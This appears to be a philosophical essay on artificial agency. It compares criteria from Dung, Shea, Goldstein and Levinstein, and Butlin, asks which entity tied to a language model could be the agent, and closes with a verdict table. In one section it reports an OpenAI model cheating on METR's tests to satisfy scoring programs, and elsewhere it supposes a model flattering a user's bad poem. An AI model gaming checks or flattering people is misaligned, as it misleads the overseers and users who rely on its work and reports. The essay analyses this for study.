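Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes rating a system on several dimensions instead of giving a single verdict: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect its surroundings directly, long-term planning and the capacity to act for reasons. A base model would rate low on these dimensions. A chat model would rate higher for goal-directedness but could affect little except through its users. A program that edits files and plans its work would rate higher on most dimensions.

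Dung's account describes the differences between AI systems better than a yes-or-no classification does. But it doesn't set a threshold for agency, because even a thermostat affects its surroundings directly and might be slightly goal-directed. The account is therefore more useful for judging which of two systems is more agentive than for deciding whether either is an agent.

Nicholas Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that theories of agency have neglected how a system's goals fit together. In a summary from April 2026, Shea explains that an agent has to trade its goals off in a reasonably stable way, or it will keep undoing its own work. Suppose a program has the goals of saving disk space and making its tests pass. It deletes a large file, finds that a test now fails, restores the file, and then deletes it again.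 Each step serves one of its goals, but the program achieves nothing by repeating them.

Theories in Dennett's tradition already require some coherence, because they attribute goals from patterns in behaviour, and a system that keeps reversing itself shows no clear pattern. Shea directs his argument at theories that look for real representations inside a system, since a system could represent each goal well and still have no stable way to choose between them. He doesn't require complete coherence, since people often lack it. He argues that systems become more agentive as their mechanisms for consistency improve, and that they need such mechanisms more as their ways of choosing actions become more complex.

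Language models are an obvious test of the criteria because several influences compete to shape what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein list text prediction, fine-tuning, the company's instructions and the user's request, with no clear hierarchy among them. They also report Millière's argument that current methods for making models behave well create only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt. Training on whole tasks should produce more unity within a task, because an attempt that undoes its own work will usually fail, but it gives less reason to expect unity between tasks.

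Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but think it is still open whether their behaviour is stable enough for desires. The Ultimatum Game provides some suggestive evidence. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously been the player who had to accept or refuse. Coding agents provide richer evidence, since they break a large job into smaller ones, write a plan, run tests and revise the plan when it fails.

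However, users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones, and a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Or all the sessions might share one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

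The second reply may make failure impossible, since almost any output could count as an attempt to please somebody. It is worth taking seriously only if it predicts something, for instance that a model will praise a bad poem when the user seems proud of it, even if the user asked for honest criticism. The first reply avoids this problem but implies that there are many more agents.

### Which thing would be the agent

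The count can vary widely in the simulated town, where a single program contains one set of weights and 25 characters. If each character makes 100 decisions, the program will run the language model at least 2,500 times.

A language model's weights have the history that the Instrumental view requires, because training changed them. But they are a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Many copies can also run at once and work against each other, as when the same model plays both sides of a chess game. Shea's requirement counts against treating all the copies as one agent.

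A running instance, such as one conversation or one attempt at a task, is a better candidate for agency. It receives inputs and produces outputs, and it can pursue one aim from start to finish. But it has no learning history of its own when it starts, so it has to inherit one from the weights, much as a copy of the frozen DQN would. If copies can inherit agency, this doesn't disqualify the instance. An instance may last only a few seconds, but that doesn't rule out minimal agency.

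The simulated character is another candidate. Butlin co-wrote a paper, listed on PhilPeople, about which of the entities associated with a language model could be a mind. According to the paper, the strongest views are that the mind is a virtual instance, a character within an instance, or a character belonging to the model more generally. The paper draws on research into "persona vectors", patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Because these patterns help to produce the text, a character could be more than a way of describing it.

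But a character's goals can differ from those of the system that produces it. If a model writes a play about a thief, a scene may succeed even though the thief fails because the police arrive. A novelist's thief isn't an agent, because the novelist's choices explain everything the thief does. It is less clear whether a chatbot's usual helpful character also has something separate from it whose choices explain what it does.

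For a program that learns by taking notes, the best candidate for the agent is the whole program, because the language model's weights don't change and the notes do nothing on their own. The program would repeat its old mistake if someone erased the note about logging in, and it couldn't act at all without the language model. Replacing the model might leave the program's goals and memories intact, so it is hard to say whether the same agent would remain.

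Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI agents built on language models are not normal agents, and that adding memory and tools doesn't remove the problems they inherit from those models. This is a good reason not to expect a program to have the stable identity of a person or a dog, but a weaker reason to deny that it has minimal agency. Minimal agency requires that a system's activity can succeed or fail, but not that the system stays the same for years.

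On Butlin's approach, the agent should be whatever learns from consequences and acts on what it has learned. This is a running instance together with its trained weights in the case of a model without a memory, and the program itself in the case of a program with one. The self-maintenance account counts none of these as agents, because none maintains itself.

### Two scores for the same behaviour

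After choosing which system to assess, an evaluator still has to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. In June 2026 METR published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on the tests. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not regard any of its estimates for the model as robust.

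The larger figure is about 24 times the smaller one and amounts to almost seven 40-hour weeks of work. Even allowing for the uncertainty, the scoring rule greatly affects the result. But the evaluators choose the rule, and they can switch from one to the other after the test without changing anything about the model or its behaviour. The choice therefore fails the test of independence from observers if it is supposed to reveal the model's own standard of success.

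The estimates show that the model often satisfied the scoring program without doing what the evaluators intended. It might have been pursuing a high score, or it might have been trying to complete the task and treated the shortcut as an acceptable method. It might also have had no stable goal and produced steps that had often earned reward in similar situations.

The model's training history could help decide between the two scores. If training rewarded the model for passing automatic checks, cheating would be a success by the standard that Butlin derives from feedback if it often passed those checks, but a failure if the checks caught and penalised most of it. METR's estimates aren't enough to tell which is true. The history may also fit more than one standard, as with the coin at the end of the level, because honest work and passing the checks usually went together.

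Further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter could tell the model that nobody will record its score, or offer a shortcut that raises the score but visibly ruins the work. If the model took the shortcut in many different cases, and found new ways to raise the score when old ones stopped working, this would be good evidence that the score was its goal. If small changes in the instructions made it switch between cheating and honest work, the behaviour would look more like the competing tendencies that Goldstein and Levinstein describe.

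### Verdicts by system and criterion

In this table, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a criterion rather than stated by the criterion's author. The second column uses the Instrumental view of 2022, and the third uses Butlin's revised criterion as given in the course slides.

| System | Learning sensitive to instrumental value (2022) | Capacity for outputs explained by that sensitivity (revised) | Individuality, asymmetry and self-generated norms | Unity of purpose | Graded profile |
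|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model trained only to predict text | No | Borderline | No | Little* | Very low* |
| Chat model tuned on single replies | Yes, within a reply* | Yes, at the level of tokens | No | Some within a conversation, little between conversations* | Low* |
| Model trained on multi-step tasks with tools | Yes* | Yes* | No, though it comes closer on asymmetry* | More within a task, uncertain between tasks* | Higher, especially for planning and effects on its surroundings* |
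| Program with memory and repeated self-evaluation | Yes, if changes to its memory count as learning* | Yes | No, though its activity affects what it does later* | Depends on how it stores and ranks its goals* | Higher, depending on its tools and its freedom to use them* |
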